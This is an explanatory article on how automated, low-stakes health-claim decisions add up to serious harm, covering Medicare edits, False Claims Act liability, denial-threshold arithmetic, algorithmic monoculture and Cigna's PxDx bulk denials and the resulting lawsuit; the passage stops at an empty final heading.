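# How low-consequence automated decisions add up to serious harm

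## Medical payment decisions and the arithmetic of small errors

Health insurers, pharmacies and benefit agencies make some decisions in such large numbers that staff could not consider each one, and they leave many of them to software. The usual justification is that a single mistake, such as a refused blood test, a prescription refilled once too often or an extra diagnosis code, should do little harm. A low-consequence decision is one that its operator or a rule treats as minor for this reason. Even if most single errors do little harm, the total can be serious, because software repeats its mistakes and a few of them cause serious harm on their own. Much of the evidence comes from health payment in the United States, where one public program handles more than a billion payment requests a year.

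### From the doctor's code to the payment

An older patient complains of tiredness. Her doctor suspects a lack of iron and orders a ferritin test, which measures the body's iron stores. She is covered by Medicare, the US public insurance for people who are 65 or older or disabled. Hers is traditional Medicare, in which the government pays for each service. The doctor's office records the reason for the test as a diagnosis code, and choosing that code may well be the last step taken by anyone who has met her. A laboratory runs the test and sends in a claim, an electronic form with her identity, the date, the diagnosis code and a code for the test itself. The code for ferritin is 82728, according to the *Medicare National Coverage Determinations (NCD) Coding Policy Manual and Change Report (ICD-10-CM)* (2026) from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs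 Medicare.

MedPAC's *Medicare payment operations and their role in identifying improper payments* (2026), a chapter by the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, describes how Medicare checks claims. Each claim goes to one of 16 private contractors, whose software runs it through automatic checks called edits. Front-end edits check for missing or invalid entries. Further edits check for duplicates and, if the service needed approval in advance, for an approval number. The software can automatically reject or deny an exact copy of an earlier claim. A claim that only resembles an earlier one goes on to more complex edits or to an employee. A two-letter modifier may show that the two aren't duplicates, for instance by indicating that a surgeon performed the same procedure on both sides of the body.

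The remaining edits compare the claim with Medicare's coverage and payment rules. More than 4.5 million of them catch codes that should not be billed together, such as a heart rhythm strip and the full electrocardiogram that already contains it, or implausible quantities, such as 13 trimmed toenails. Others compare the diagnosis with a list of covered reasons. CMS's *Laboratory National Coverage Determination Edit Software* (2026) describes the nationally uniform software module that does this for laboratory tests. The module applies 23 national coverage rules, and CMS revises it quarterly as necessary. The October 2026 revision added and deleted diagnosis codes for iron, thyroid and blood glucose tests, among others. If the tired patient's code is on the iron list, her claim passes. If the office picked a vaguer code that is not on the list, the claim can fail without anyone opening her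 medical record, even though the test was sensible.

According to MedPAC, people review "a small number" of claims case by case. The law gives a contractor 30 days to pay a clean claim, meaning one that complies with every policy and needs no further investigation, before it owes interest. In fiscal year 2023 the contractors processed more than 1.1 billion claims and paid out $431.5 billion, or about $380 a claim. *Medicare Reviews Less Than 1% of Claims*, published by AAPC, an association of medical coders, cites an older finding by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress. The GAO found that all four types of review contractor together examined less than 1% of the billion-odd claims of 2012. Automated checks also seem to stop more money than claim reviews do in cases of suspected fraud. In figures listed by the GAO for fiscal years 2022 to 2024, CMS estimated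 that automated denials stopped $132 million in payments and reviews of claims before payment stopped $27 million. Both sums are small beside the roughly $8 billion that CMS credits to cancelling or deactivating providers' right to bill.

In 2024 the contractors initially denied 8% of claims from hospitals and other institutions, 10% of claims from doctors, laboratories and similar providers, and 14% of claims for medical equipment. Ten percent of the roughly 950 million claims in the second group would be 95 million denials a year. These would not all be errors, since duplicate claims, for example, should be denied. But with this many claims, even a low error rate can mean a large number of wrong decisions.

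CMS measures improper payments every year by having reviewers compare a random sample of claims, about 37,500 in 2025, with the rules and the medical records. In the latest review, improper payments were an estimated 6.6% of spending, or $28.8 billion. The rate was 24.2% for equipment suppliers and 3.2% for most inpatient hospital care. Missing or insufficient documentation accounted for 68% of the total, so many of these payments may have gone to care that the patient needed. Because the 6.6% is a share of dollars, the share of claims paid in error could be much higher or lower if mistakes cluster in cheap or expensive claims. When a contractor finds an improper payment, it must try to recover the money from the provider, a practice known as "pay and chase".

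In Medicare's drug benefit, by contrast, a pharmacy sends its claim for a prescription to a private drug plan, usually through a company that administers the plan's benefits. The Justice Department's *Complaint-in-Intervention of the United States of America* (2019), filed against the pharmacy company Omnicare, lists what the claim contains: the prescriber, the date of the prescription, the quantity, the number of refills the prescriber authorized and the number of times the pharmacy has filled it. The plan pays the pharmacy and sends CMS a summary record, which CMS later uses to settle accounts with the plan. The payer has these data fields to go on and relies on the pharmacy's system to fill them in accurately.

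### Approval in advance, private plans and payment by diagnosis

Prior authorization is an insurer's approval that a provider needs before giving a service. Traditional Medicare requires it for few services and items, such as eyelid surgery, spinal stimulators and power wheelchairs. Spending on an item tends to drop once approval is required. MedPAC reports, for example, that payments for braces fell 85% between 2021 and 2024. That figure doesn't show how much of the drop came from unnecessary braces and how much from braces that patients needed but went without. In 2026 CMS began testing a new version of prior authorization, called WISeR, in parts of six states. Companies with expertise in artificial intelligence review requests for selected services and earn a percentage of the wasteful spending they prevent, adjusted for their performance on measures that include providers' experience.

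In Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, the government pays an insurer a monthly sum for each member, and the insurer pays the doctors and hospitals. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) reports that about 34.9 million people, 55% of those eligible, had such a plan in 2025, and projects payments of $615 billion for 2026, or $16,242 per member. Because the sum does not rise when a member uses more care, the plan saves money on every service it avoids paying for. MedPAC counts this as an incentive to reduce unnecessary services, but the incentive is just as strong for necessary ones. Plans are also allowed to use prior authorization far more freely than traditional Medicare does.

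Paying plans a flat sum per member would also reward them for attracting healthy people and avoiding sick ones. Medicare therefore uses risk adjustment, paying a plan more for members whose recorded diagnoses predict higher costs. Each member gets a risk score based on age, sex, disability, diagnoses and other personal characteristics. American Action Forum's *Risk Adjustment and Coding in Medicare Advantage* explains that a score of 1.0 represents the average expected cost in traditional Medicare. A higher score means the patient is expected to cost more.

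The payment itself is a multiplication, which MedPAC's *Medicare Advantage Program Payment System* (2025) sets out. A plan bids the amount it wants for covering an average person. CMS compares the bid with a benchmark tied to what traditional Medicare spends in the same county. If the bid is at or below the benchmark, the bid becomes the base rate; if it is above, the benchmark does, and members pay the difference as a premium. CMS then pays

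monthly payment = base rate × risk score,

plus, for plans that bid low, a rebate of 50% to 70% of the gap between benchmark and bid, which the plan must spend on extra benefits. With an invented base rate of $1,000 a month, a diagnosis that raises a member's score from 1.0 to 1.3 brings the plan another $300 a month, or $3,600 a year. The plan receives that money whatever it then spends on the condition.

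Plans send CMS diagnosis codes with their records of members' visits. They also submit codes from chart reviews, in which they later search medical records for diagnoses that the visit records left out. According to the Justice Department's *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Pay $556M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*, a code counts only if the record of a face-to-face visit supports the diagnosis and, for an outpatient visit, the condition required or affected care, treatment or management at that visit. An old illness that the doctor did not deal with that day does not count, even if the patient had it.

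The public cost of extra diagnosis coding is disputed. MedPAC projects that risk scores in Medicare Advantage will be about 10% higher in 2026 than the same people would have in traditional Medicare. CMS cuts all the plans' scores by 5.9% to compensate, which leaves them 3.5% too high (1.10 × 0.941 = 1.035). MedPAC rounds this to 4% and estimates the cost at $22 billion, or roughly $580 per member. Buck (2026) contests the estimate in *MedPAC*, a memo for the insurance industry group Better Medicare Alliance, citing an analysis in which CMS leaders put the difference in coding at only 1.5% to 2%. Part of the difference MedPAC projects comes from plans recording real illnesses that doctors in traditional Medicare leave out, so its figure does not measure false codes. CMS estimated the effect of unsupported codes separately by checking the records of 930 members, and concluded that 6.1% of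 payments to plans for 2023, or $23.7 billion, were improper. The two amounts are close, but MedPAC warns that they measure different things and only partly overlap.

### The False Claims Act

The False Claims Act, whose oldest provisions date from the nineteenth century, is the main legal tool against wrongful payment. The U.S. Code's *False claims* section holds liable anyone who knowingly presents a false claim for government money, causes someone else to present one, or makes a false record material to such a claim. A record is material if it could influence the payment.

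"Knowingly" covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance of the truth, and reckless disregard of it, and the government need not prove an intent to defraud. A programming mistake that nobody has noticed is not a knowing falsehood, but the case for reckless disregard becomes much stronger if auditors and employees have reported the mistake and management leaves the program running. According to PolicyRisk, an insurance reference site, the Supreme Court decided in 2023 that knowledge depends on what the defendant actually believed, whatever reading of the rules a court later finds correct.

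A defendant owes three times the government's loss, plus a civil penalty for each false claim. A defendant who reports the violation within 30 days of learning of it, before any proceedings have begun, and cooperates fully may owe only double damages. The penalty rises with inflation; PolicyRisk gives a range of $13,946 to $27,894 as of 2024. For a false claim of $40, the tripled damages are $120, so even the lowest penalty is more than a hundred times as large. For 100,000 such claims, the damages would be $12 million and the penalties at least $1.39 billion. Defendants therefore face the heaviest sanctions for small false claims in large numbers. Sums this large also give defendants good reason to settle before a court rules, which helps explain why so many cases close without a finding of liability.

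The Act also covers anyone who knowingly avoids an obligation to pay the government, and it expressly counts keeping an overpayment as such an obligation. Under a 2010 statute described in the Justice Department's complaint against Omnicare, anyone who identifies an overpayment from Medicare or Medicaid must report and return it within 60 days. A company that overbills by mistake can therefore become liable if it discovers the error and keeps the money.

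The False Claims Act lets private whistleblowers sue in the government's name. The suit stays under seal for at least 60 days so that the Justice Department can investigate. The department may then take over the case, and if it declines, the whistleblower may continue alone. A successful whistleblower typically receives 15% to 30% of the recovery, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 suits that year, and health care accounted for $5.7 billion of the $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments. Insiders are well placed to bring these cases because they can see the internal reports and program settings that show a small error is systematic, which no single patient or claim can show.

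These provisions protect the Treasury. The Act's list of violations does not include refusing a patient a service that the insurance should have covered. A wrongful payment of $300 can carry triple damages, but a patient wrongly denied a $300 service has to seek a remedy outside the Act, usually through an appeal.

### How small errors add up

The harm done by a system that makes many small decisions can be written as

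total harm = N × e × u + N × e × r × S.

N is the number of decisions, e is the error rate, and u is the unit loss, which is the average loss from one wrong decision, excluding severe cases. The second term adds the severe cases: r is the share of errors that lead to a severe outcome, and S is the loss from one such outcome. A complete average would already include these cases, but the formula keeps them separate because anyone who estimates the unit loss from typical errors will leave them out.

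In a hypothetical example, a system makes 10 million decisions with an error rate of 1%, which produces 100,000 errors. At $40 each, they cost $4 million. If one error in 1,000 also leads to an injury that costs $500,000, perhaps because a patient skips a test that would have caught a disease early, the 100 injuries add $50 million. The total is then $54 million, an average of $540 per error, although 999 out of 1,000 errors cost only $40. Refunding the $40 for every error would still leave $50 million of harm.

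In this example, the severe cases cause more total loss than all the other errors once they occur more often than once in 12,500 errors, since $500,000 divided by 12,500 is $40. Few organisations could rule out a frequency that low by checking, so an operator could examine a good deal of evidence and still honestly report a loss of $40 per error. An auditor who examined 200 known errors would have about an 82% chance of finding no injuries. A random sample of 37,500 decisions, the size of CMS's annual sample of claims, would have about a 69% chance of containing none of the 100 injuries. An injury may also be missing from the payment file because it happens months later, in a hospital where no one has reason to connect it with a denied test.

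The formula uses a single error rate for the whole system, which can hide much higher rates in small groups. The overall rate can be 1% even if the rate is 50% for the few patients with an unusual diagnosis. If those patients are also the most likely to be harmed, r rises with the error rate, and the total harm is greater than the figure calculated from the averages.

### When a denial pays

Errors come in two directions, and a system that makes fewer of one usually makes more of the other. Let p be the probability that a claim is improper, D the cost of a wrongful denial and P the cost of a wrongful payment. A denial is a mistake if the claim was proper, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × D. A payment is a mistake if the claim was improper, so its expected cost is p × P. Denying is the cheaper choice when

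(1 − p) × D < p × P, that is, when p > D / (D + P).

This is a standard result in machine learning. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived it for any choice between two labels with unequal error costs. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives the same formula, in which the threshold is the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the two error costs. The threshold is 50% only if both errors cost the same. In Elkan's example, a bank can rationally refuse a large credit card transaction that is most likely legitimate, because it loses much more from one fraud than from one annoyed customer.

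For a $300 claim, a wrongful payment costs the insurer $300, while a wrongful denial adds a cost only if the patient appeals. If 5% of patients appeal, all of them win, and each appeal costs the insurer $400 in handling on top of the $300 it already owed, then D, the expected cost of a wrongful denial, is 5% of $400, or $20. The threshold is 20 / 320, or 6.25%. Under this rule, the insurer does best to deny any such claim with more than a 6.25% chance of being improper, including some that are more than 90% likely to be valid.

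If a wrongful denial costs the patient $600, because she pays the bill at a higher price, loses time or goes without care, then D is $600 and the threshold is 600 / 900, or 66.7%. Any claim with a chance of being improper between 6.25% and 66.7% should be denied if only the insurer's losses count, but paid if the patient's losses are included.

If an insurer denies 1,000 claims that each have a 10% chance of being improper, it avoids $30,000 in improper payments and spends $18,000 on appeals, a net gain of $12,000. The 900 patients with valid claims lose a total of $540,000.

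The appeal rate, meaning the share of denials that someone appeals, does most of the work in the insurer's calculation:

| Loss counted as D, for a $300 claim | D | Deny when the chance that the claim is improper exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer's appeal costs, nobody appeals | $0 | 0% |
| Insurer's appeal costs, 5% appeal | $20 | 6.25% |
| Insurer's appeal costs, 25% appeal | $100 | 25% |
| Insurer's appeal costs, everyone appeals | $400 | 57.1% |
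| Patient's loss | $600 | 66.7% |
| Patient's loss and insurer's costs at 5% appeals | $620 | 67.4% |

Severe outcomes also raise the threshold for denying a claim. Suppose the $40 errors in the earlier example were wrongful denials of $300 claims. A loss of $40 per error would set the threshold at 11.8%, but the true average loss of $540 would set it at 64.3%. Leaving out the rare injuries therefore understates the total harm and leads to too many denials.

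The calculation rests on several simplifications. It needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about one in ten claims given a 10% chance of being improper really are improper. *To do or not to do* (2021) points out that a score that only ranks cases from more to less suspicious is not enough. The calculation also allows only two actions, although an insurer can ask for the medical record before deciding. It assumes that money wrongly paid is lost, although pay and chase recovers some of it and so lowers P. It converts pain and delay into dollars. It assigns the same error costs to every $300 claim, although denying a pregnancy test and denying a cancer test of the same price may have very different consequences. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* notes that the theory can handle such differences by giving each record its own threshold, but someone then has to estimate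 D for each record.

The $20 figure understates the insurer's financial incentive to deny valid claims, because it takes correct payment as the baseline and so doesn't count the $300 kept after a wrongful denial as a gain. An insurer that pays the valid claim is out $300. An insurer that denies it pays nothing in 95% of cases and $700 in the other 5%, an average of $35, and ends up $265 better off. Elkan requires that a wrong label cost more than a right one, and shows that if this condition fails for only one of the two classes, the best policy is to give every case the same label. Here that would mean denying every claim. The formula omits the reasons an insurer would not do this, including regulation, its reputation, the loss of customers and honesty.

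An insurer doesn't have to calculate any of this to act on it. An edit that denies every claim with an unlisted diagnosis uses no probabilities, but it still strikes a balance between the two errors, and one can ask what value of D would justify that balance. The same question applies to a Medicare Advantage plan deciding whether to submit a doubtful diagnosis code. An unsupported code brings the plan money, and costs it something only if the plan is audited, has to repay under a repayment rule, or is held liable under the False Claims Act.

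### Errors from one shared rule

The total-harm formula would give the same expected number for a hundred clerks and for one program with the same error rate, but the pattern of errors would be very different. If clerks decide 1,000 claims of one type, each with an independent 1% chance of error, about 10 claims go wrong, and in most batches between 4 and 16 do. If one rule decides all the claims, and there is a 1% chance that the rule is wrong about this type, then usually no claim goes wrong and occasionally all 1,000 do. The average is still 10. Statisticians call the rule's errors correlated, meaning that if one claim is decided wrongly, the others probably are too.

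When errors are correlated, resubmitting a rejected claim does not help the patient. If clerks independently reject 1% of valid claims, the chance that a valid claim is rejected twice is one in 10,000. If a faulty rule causes the rejections, that chance stays at one in 100 because the same code is checked against the same list each time. A patient who needs an affected test every month will have the claim rejected every month.

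Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, after the practice of planting a single crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that when many decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, their decisions can get worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than what each would use alone. This can happen in normal operation, without a sudden shock. Bommasani (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested whether shared components make the same people lose repeatedly. Shared training data did so reliably, and the effect was generally stronger for individuals than for groups. Tests with shared general-purpose models gave mixed results. Who loses is partly a matter of luck. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a task can have many equally accurate models that disagree about particular people, so a different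 program with the same error rate would have refused someone else.

Raghavan has since argued the other side, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). When firms hire from a common pool of applicants, they argue, a shared algorithm need not shut more people out, because the number of jobs is fixed and so is the number of people without one. With three candidates, two firms and rankings drawn at random, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of ending up jobless whether or not the firms share a ranking.

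That argument does not carry over well to medical claims. Paying for one patient's ferritin test does not use up a place that another patient wanted, and a faulty rule can refuse any number of valid claims. Hedden and Raghavan grant that where everyone above a fixed score succeeds, a person has better chances under many algorithms than under one. They set this case aside for hiring because it would require extra jobs, but claims payment is much closer to it. However, a patient normally cannot take a denied claim to a rival insurer, so more variety in rules between companies would help her little. She is hurt by the correlation between one system's decisions on her claims, across months and resubmissions.

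They also point out that a bad pattern may be easier to detect and remove when outcomes follow directly from a single algorithm, which applies more strongly to payment than to hiring. Suppose clerks make wrongful denials at random in 1% of files. A checker has to reread about 100 files to find each one, and correcting it does nothing to prevent the next. If a program makes the same number of wrongful denials because a list lacks one diagnosis code, a table of denials by code will show that nearly every claim with that code is denied. One change repairs the rule, and the operator can run the stored claims again and pay what it owes. Human errors can also follow a pattern, since reviewers who share a manual or a quota can all make the same mistake, but they leave a less tidy record of how they made it.

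Only someone who can see the whole table can find the faulty row, though, and that is usually the operator. A patient sees one refused test, and a laboratory sees only its own customers. The operator also needs a reason to look, and the $20 that a wrongful denial costs it, by the calculation above, is a weak one. The software keeps refusing the same test until CMS adds the missing diagnosis to its laboratory module, which changes the result for every laboratory in the country on the same day.

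## Cigna's bulk denials of small medical claims

Private insurers also check small claims by comparing the procedure with the diagnosis. Cigna, which insures or administers health plans for about 18 million people, does this with a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". The software works much like Medicare's laboratory module, but at Cigna a company doctor signs each denial. The dispute over PxDx is mostly about how much that doctor decides.

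The process became widely known in March 2023, when the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. The reporters used internal company records and interviews with former employees, several of whom spoke anonymously. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete".

### From mismatch to signature

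Alan Muney, a former pediatrician, led the team that built PxDx after Cigna recruited him in 2010 to look for savings. Insurers' usual process for denying a claim on medical grounds was slow. Staff entered the claim, a nurse screened it, and a doctor on the insurer's staff, called a medical director, made the decision. Former executives said a denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process. That could be more than the bill for a small claim, so Cigna often paid it.

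Cigna's PxDx system made it easy to refuse claims. Cigna lists in advance the diagnoses for which it will pay for a given service. For a vitamin D test there are more than 200 accepted codes, according to Cigna's web page *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*. After the test, the provider sends in a claim, and the software checks whether its diagnosis code is on the list. If it is, Cigna pays automatically, without anyone reviewing the claim. If it isn't, the claim goes with other mismatches to a medical director, who signs the denials in a batch and is the only person involved in them.

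Accounts conflict on what the doctor does before signing a denial. One former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, "We literally click and submit," and said 50 claims took ten seconds. Two former Cigna doctors said the claims lacked even basic information such as the patient's race and gender. Cigna told the reporters it was "incorrect" that its doctors reject claims without examining them. The *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) is a court filing that sets out both sides' positions in a lawsuit over PxDx. In it, Cigna's lawyers wrote that the doctor considers the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information from the claim, and approves the denial only if he or she agrees with it.

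Even by Cigna's account, the director does not look at the patient's medical record. A doctor who has two codes and a policy has little more information than the software used, and so has hardly any basis for reaching a different decision. Before signing, the director could catch a software error, such as the rejection of a code that is on the list, but could not discover that the patient's condition justified the test.

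The size of the batches is also in dispute. The plaintiffs allege that doctors denied claims hundreds or thousands at a time. According to Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*, Cigna says a doctor receives no more than 50 at once. That figure agrees with the former doctor's description.

In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an algorithm. A fixed procedure for matching codes is an algorithm in the ordinary computing sense. But neither the reporters nor the plaintiffs have produced evidence that it uses machine learning, and the process as Muney described it doesn't need any.

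### One hundred hours of review

Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to the company documents that ProPublica obtained. That comes to

300,000 × 1.2 seconds = 360,000 seconds = 100 hours.

One medical director, Cheryl Dopke, denied 121,000 claims in January and February. At the average pace, these denials would have taken her about 40 hours. Another director handled more than 80,000 claims, and a third handled more than 63,000. If all these figures cover the same two months, three doctors signed most of the denials.

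Spending five minutes on each of the 300,000 claims would have taken Cigna 25,000 hours, equivalent to more than 70 doctors working full time for two months. Muney said manual review would mean hiring many more medical directors and called it an "administrative hassle".

The counts come from a spreadsheet that Cigna used as a monthly scorecard for its medical directors. Former Cigna doctors told the reporters that the numbers in its "PxDx" column were total denials, and Cigna didn't answer detailed questions about them. In the *Joint Scheduling Report*, Cigna's lawyers called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and promised that the evidence would show this, but they gave no other figure. An average can also hide variation, since a doctor might sign most batches at once and spend several minutes on a few claims. But even at ten times the reported average, a doctor would have 12 seconds per claim,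 which is too short to read a medical record.

### A $350 blood test

In the fall of 2021, Nick van Terheyden, a 58-year-old in Maryland, had persistent bone pain. His doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, which can weaken the bones if untreated, and a blood test confirmed it. In early 2022 Cigna, which managed his employer's health plan, sent him a letter with Dopke's signature, refusing to pay the $350 for the test because it was not "medically necessary".

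Van Terheyden, who is a doctor himself, appealed. In April, a second Cigna medical director upheld the denial, saying that van Terheyden's records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although documenting one would normally have required a test. He then used his right to an external review. In late June, seven months after the test, a doctor from an independent review company found that it had been medically necessary and noted that van Terheyden was at risk of a fracture without supplements, and Cigna paid the bill.

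The first denial came from a batch signature, but the second came from a doctor who had considered the patient's records, so more time per claim would not have been enough to prevent this error. If the coverage policy requires an earlier diagnosis, a careful reviewer who follows it will deny the patient's claim just as the software does. Reversing the decision took someone outside Cigna and a patient willing to spend months contesting a $350 bill.

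### What Cigna expected to save

A 2014 company presentation sets out Cigna's reasoning for adding autonomic nervous system testing to the PxDx list. The test checks heart rate, sweating and balance, and can help detect nerve damage from diabetes and other diseases. It takes about an hour and costs a few hundred dollars. Cigna was then paying every claim for it without review. Company officials estimated that PxDx would deny more than 17,800 claims a year that Cigna had previously paid, and save roughly $2.4 million in medical costs. They acknowledged that the change would create "a negative customer experience" and might raise patients' own costs.

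These denials were worth making only because a doctor could sign them in bulk. The expected saving works out at about $135 per denied claim. If each denial had cost even $200 to process in the old way, the total would have been $3.6 million, more than the expected saving.

Muney said that PxDx had "undoubtedly saved billions of dollars", which is arithmetically possible. At 300,000 denials every two months and $135 each, the savings would be about $240 million a year, or $2.4 billion over a decade. This assumes that the nerve test was typical and that early 2022 was a normal period.

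ProPublica reports that Cigna estimated in a corporate document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. The same rate reduced the insurer's cost of a wrongful denial to $20 in the earlier example. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who now runs a company that helps doctors in disputes with insurers, said that an insurer could deny everything and see which claims came back on appeal, and that this "makes sense" from a cost perspective. Howrigon had no part in developing PxDx, so this is his view of the incentive, not evidence of what its designers intended.

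A former Cigna executive who helped conceive the program said that he and his colleagues thought it might fall into a "legal gray zone", and that the company's lawyers approved it. The Maryland Insurance Administration said that doctors who rubber-stamped the software's output would find it difficult to meet the state's requirements for individual review. The regulator was responding to a reporter's description and had not investigated.

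### Cigna's defence

Three days after patients filed the California lawsuit, Cigna (2023) published a press release defending PxDx, and its web page makes the same case at greater length. Cigna first argues that nobody goes without care, because the review happens after treatment. This is true of the service being billed. Van Terheyden had his blood test, and the denial affected only who would pay for it. But he received a bill, and Cigna's officials had foreseen such costs in 2014.

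Cigna says that most patients pay nothing extra, since a provider in its network should not bill them for a claim that PxDx denies. In the *Joint Scheduling Report*, its lawyers said only that "most of" its contracts with network providers include this protection, and that patients who went outside the network may or may not have received bills. When this protection applies, the doctor or laboratory loses the money instead. A patient who has paid $350 for a denied test might also decline the next one, but the investigation and the court filings contain no evidence of how often that happens.

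Second, PxDx applies only to about 50 common, low-cost services, such as chemical peels, dermabrasion and vitamin D tests. The former employees agreed that the services typically cost a few hundred dollars. But Howrigon and others observed that patients tend to pay small bills without appealing. The price of a test is also a poor guide to its medical importance. A short list of services can still cover a great many claims. Cigna says that it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through PxDx. If it denied the remaining 6%, then 300,000 denials in two months would correspond to about 5 million claims. Cigna also points out that PxDx denials are less than 1% of its total claims, but that percentage depends on how many claims Cigna handles and has no bearing on whether the denials were correct.

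Cigna's third argument is that PxDx speeds up payment. This may be true for services that Cigna used to review by hand, since automatic payment is certainly faster than a nurse's review. But Cigna was already paying every claim for the nerve test without review, so PxDx could not have made those payments faster, and the officials who proposed the change expected it to produce denials. Howrigon made the same objection to the program as a whole, saying that Cigna had been paying these claims before and then stopped. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna admitted that it has used PxDx both to facilitate payment and to determine whether services are medically necessary.

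Cigna also says that other insurers and Medicare do much the same. Muney said that his group had built a similar system at UnitedHealthcare, and that company did not directly say whether it uses one. ProPublica wrote that Medicare's software is different because it stops wrongly coded claims but doesn't reject payment on medical grounds. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because Medicare's laboratory module also refuses tests over an unlisted diagnosis. Cigna argues that its process is more generous than Medicare's, since a treating doctor can discuss a denial with a medical director and resubmit the claim with a corrected code. The comparison with Medicare is fair as a description of the software, but it doesn't show that the method is accurate just because others use it. It also doesn't settle whether Cigna kept its promises, because the plaintiffs say that their plans guaranteed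 a decision by a medical director.

Cigna adds that it does not profit from denials, because the savings go to the employers and other clients whose plans it administers, and that its doctors have no incentive to deny claims. The point about profit is plausible where an employer pays its workers' claims and hires Cigna to process them. But Cigna also sells its own insurance, and an unpaid claim under one of those plans reduces Cigna's costs.

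Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her...*, reported the account of Debby Day, a doctor who worked for the company for nearly 15 years. Day said that her bosses cared more about speed than accuracy and warned her in 2020 that she might lose her job if she didn't work faster. She said doctors met their targets by denying requests. This is one former employee's account, and it concerns requests for approval before treatment, not PxDx, but it suggests how a speed target can favour denials even if no one earns a bonus for them.

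In its motion to dismiss the lawsuit, Cigna (2024) relied on Muney's explanation that PxDx let the company cheaply identify claims that it "had a right to deny". This argument is serious because health plans do not promise to pay for every test, and unneeded tests raise costs for everyone in the plan. But a mismatch shows only that the claim form lacks an accepted diagnosis, and the patient may have one that the doctor's office miscoded. Relying on Muney is also awkward for Cigna because he told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviews PxDx claims.

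### Kisting-Leung v. Cigna

The lawsuit began on 24 July 2023 in a federal court in California. By 2024 it had six named plaintiffs, led by Suzanne Kisting-Leung, whose ultrasound Cigna had refused to pay for. They sought to represent everyone in a similar position. Under ERISA, the 1974 federal law on employee benefit plans, they claimed that Cigna had wrongly denied them benefits and had breached its fiduciary duty to run a plan according to its terms and in the members' interest. They also claimed that Cigna had violated California's unfair competition law by letting software make medical decisions.

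Judge Dale Drozd decided Cigna's motion to dismiss in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), filed on 31 March 2025. The results differed by plaintiff:

| Plaintiffs | Denied benefits | Fiduciary duty | California law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kisting-Leung, Thornhill, Bredlow | Failed: cited no plan terms | Failed: no standing | Failed: no standing |
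| Rentsch | Failed: too late, and cited no plan terms | Survived | Failed: too late |
| Dababneh, Abbas | Failed: cited no plan terms | Survived | Survived |

To have standing, a plaintiff must have suffered an injury that the challenged conduct caused and that a court can remedy. Cigna submitted a sworn statement from Julie Kessel, one of its medical officers, that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter to the patient and the provider. Cigna had no such letters for Kisting-Leung, Thornhill and Bredlow. The plaintiffs replied that Cigna often conceals its use of PxDx, but they offered no evidence. Drozd found no genuine dispute that Cigna had handled the three claims without PxDx.

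These plaintiffs still had standing to sue over the denials themselves, since losing a benefit is an injury whatever process led to it. The other two claims challenged the use of PxDx, which could not have caused these plaintiffs' losses because Cigna hadn't used it in their cases.

The benefits claim then failed for all six for a different reason, which was that the complaint did not identify the terms in each plan that covered the services. Kisting-Leung had quoted Cigna's coverage policy on ultrasounds, but that policy is a guideline for deciding claims, not the plan itself. Drozd did not decide whether any of the six denials was medically correct.

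Randall Rentsch's case shows how hard it can be for a patient to learn which process refused a claim. He said he learned from ProPublica's article in 2023 that Cigna used PxDx. But his complaint mentioned a 2016 denial letter that referred to PxDx, and because of that letter Drozd held that he had sued too late under California law. His fiduciary claim survived because its time limit depends on actual knowledge. A few weeks later, in its answer to the complaint, Cigna denied sending Rentsch the letter.

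The plaintiffs alleged that their plans promised that a medical director would decide medical necessity, and Cigna replied that its directors did. In the most important part of the ruling, Drozd held that a plan with this wording does not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He called Cigna's reading an abuse of discretion, even assuming the law gave the company wide latitude to interpret the plan. He applied the same reasoning to the California claim and added that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the software. ERISA overrides many state laws on employee plans, but Drozd found that California's requirement of a licensed professional falls under an exception because it regulates insurance.

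Drozd ruled on what the plan language means. At this stage a judge takes the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true, so he did not decide whether Cigna's doctors merely pushed a button. The plaintiffs still have to prove their allegations.

The plaintiffs chose not to amend the complaint, which left three of them in the case. Abdulhussein Abbas then dropped out by agreement in August 2026. The *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026) gives no reason. Samantha Dababneh and Rentsch remain, and Dababneh is now the only plaintiff on the California claim. According to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on 24 August, Cigna had by then produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The two sides are sharing witness interviews with *Snyder v. Cigna*, a similar suit in Connecticut. They asked the court to set a deadline of 29 October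 2026 for the plaintiffs to request class certification (permission to sue on behalf of all similar patients), with the last brief due in March 2027.

That request matters a great deal because few people could afford to sue over a $350 test alone. Cigna argues that the claims are too different to try together. Each service has its own coverage policy, only some patients appealed, and some never had to pay. The plaintiffs answer that Cigna put all these claims through one process, and that they are challenging that process.

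### The missing error rate

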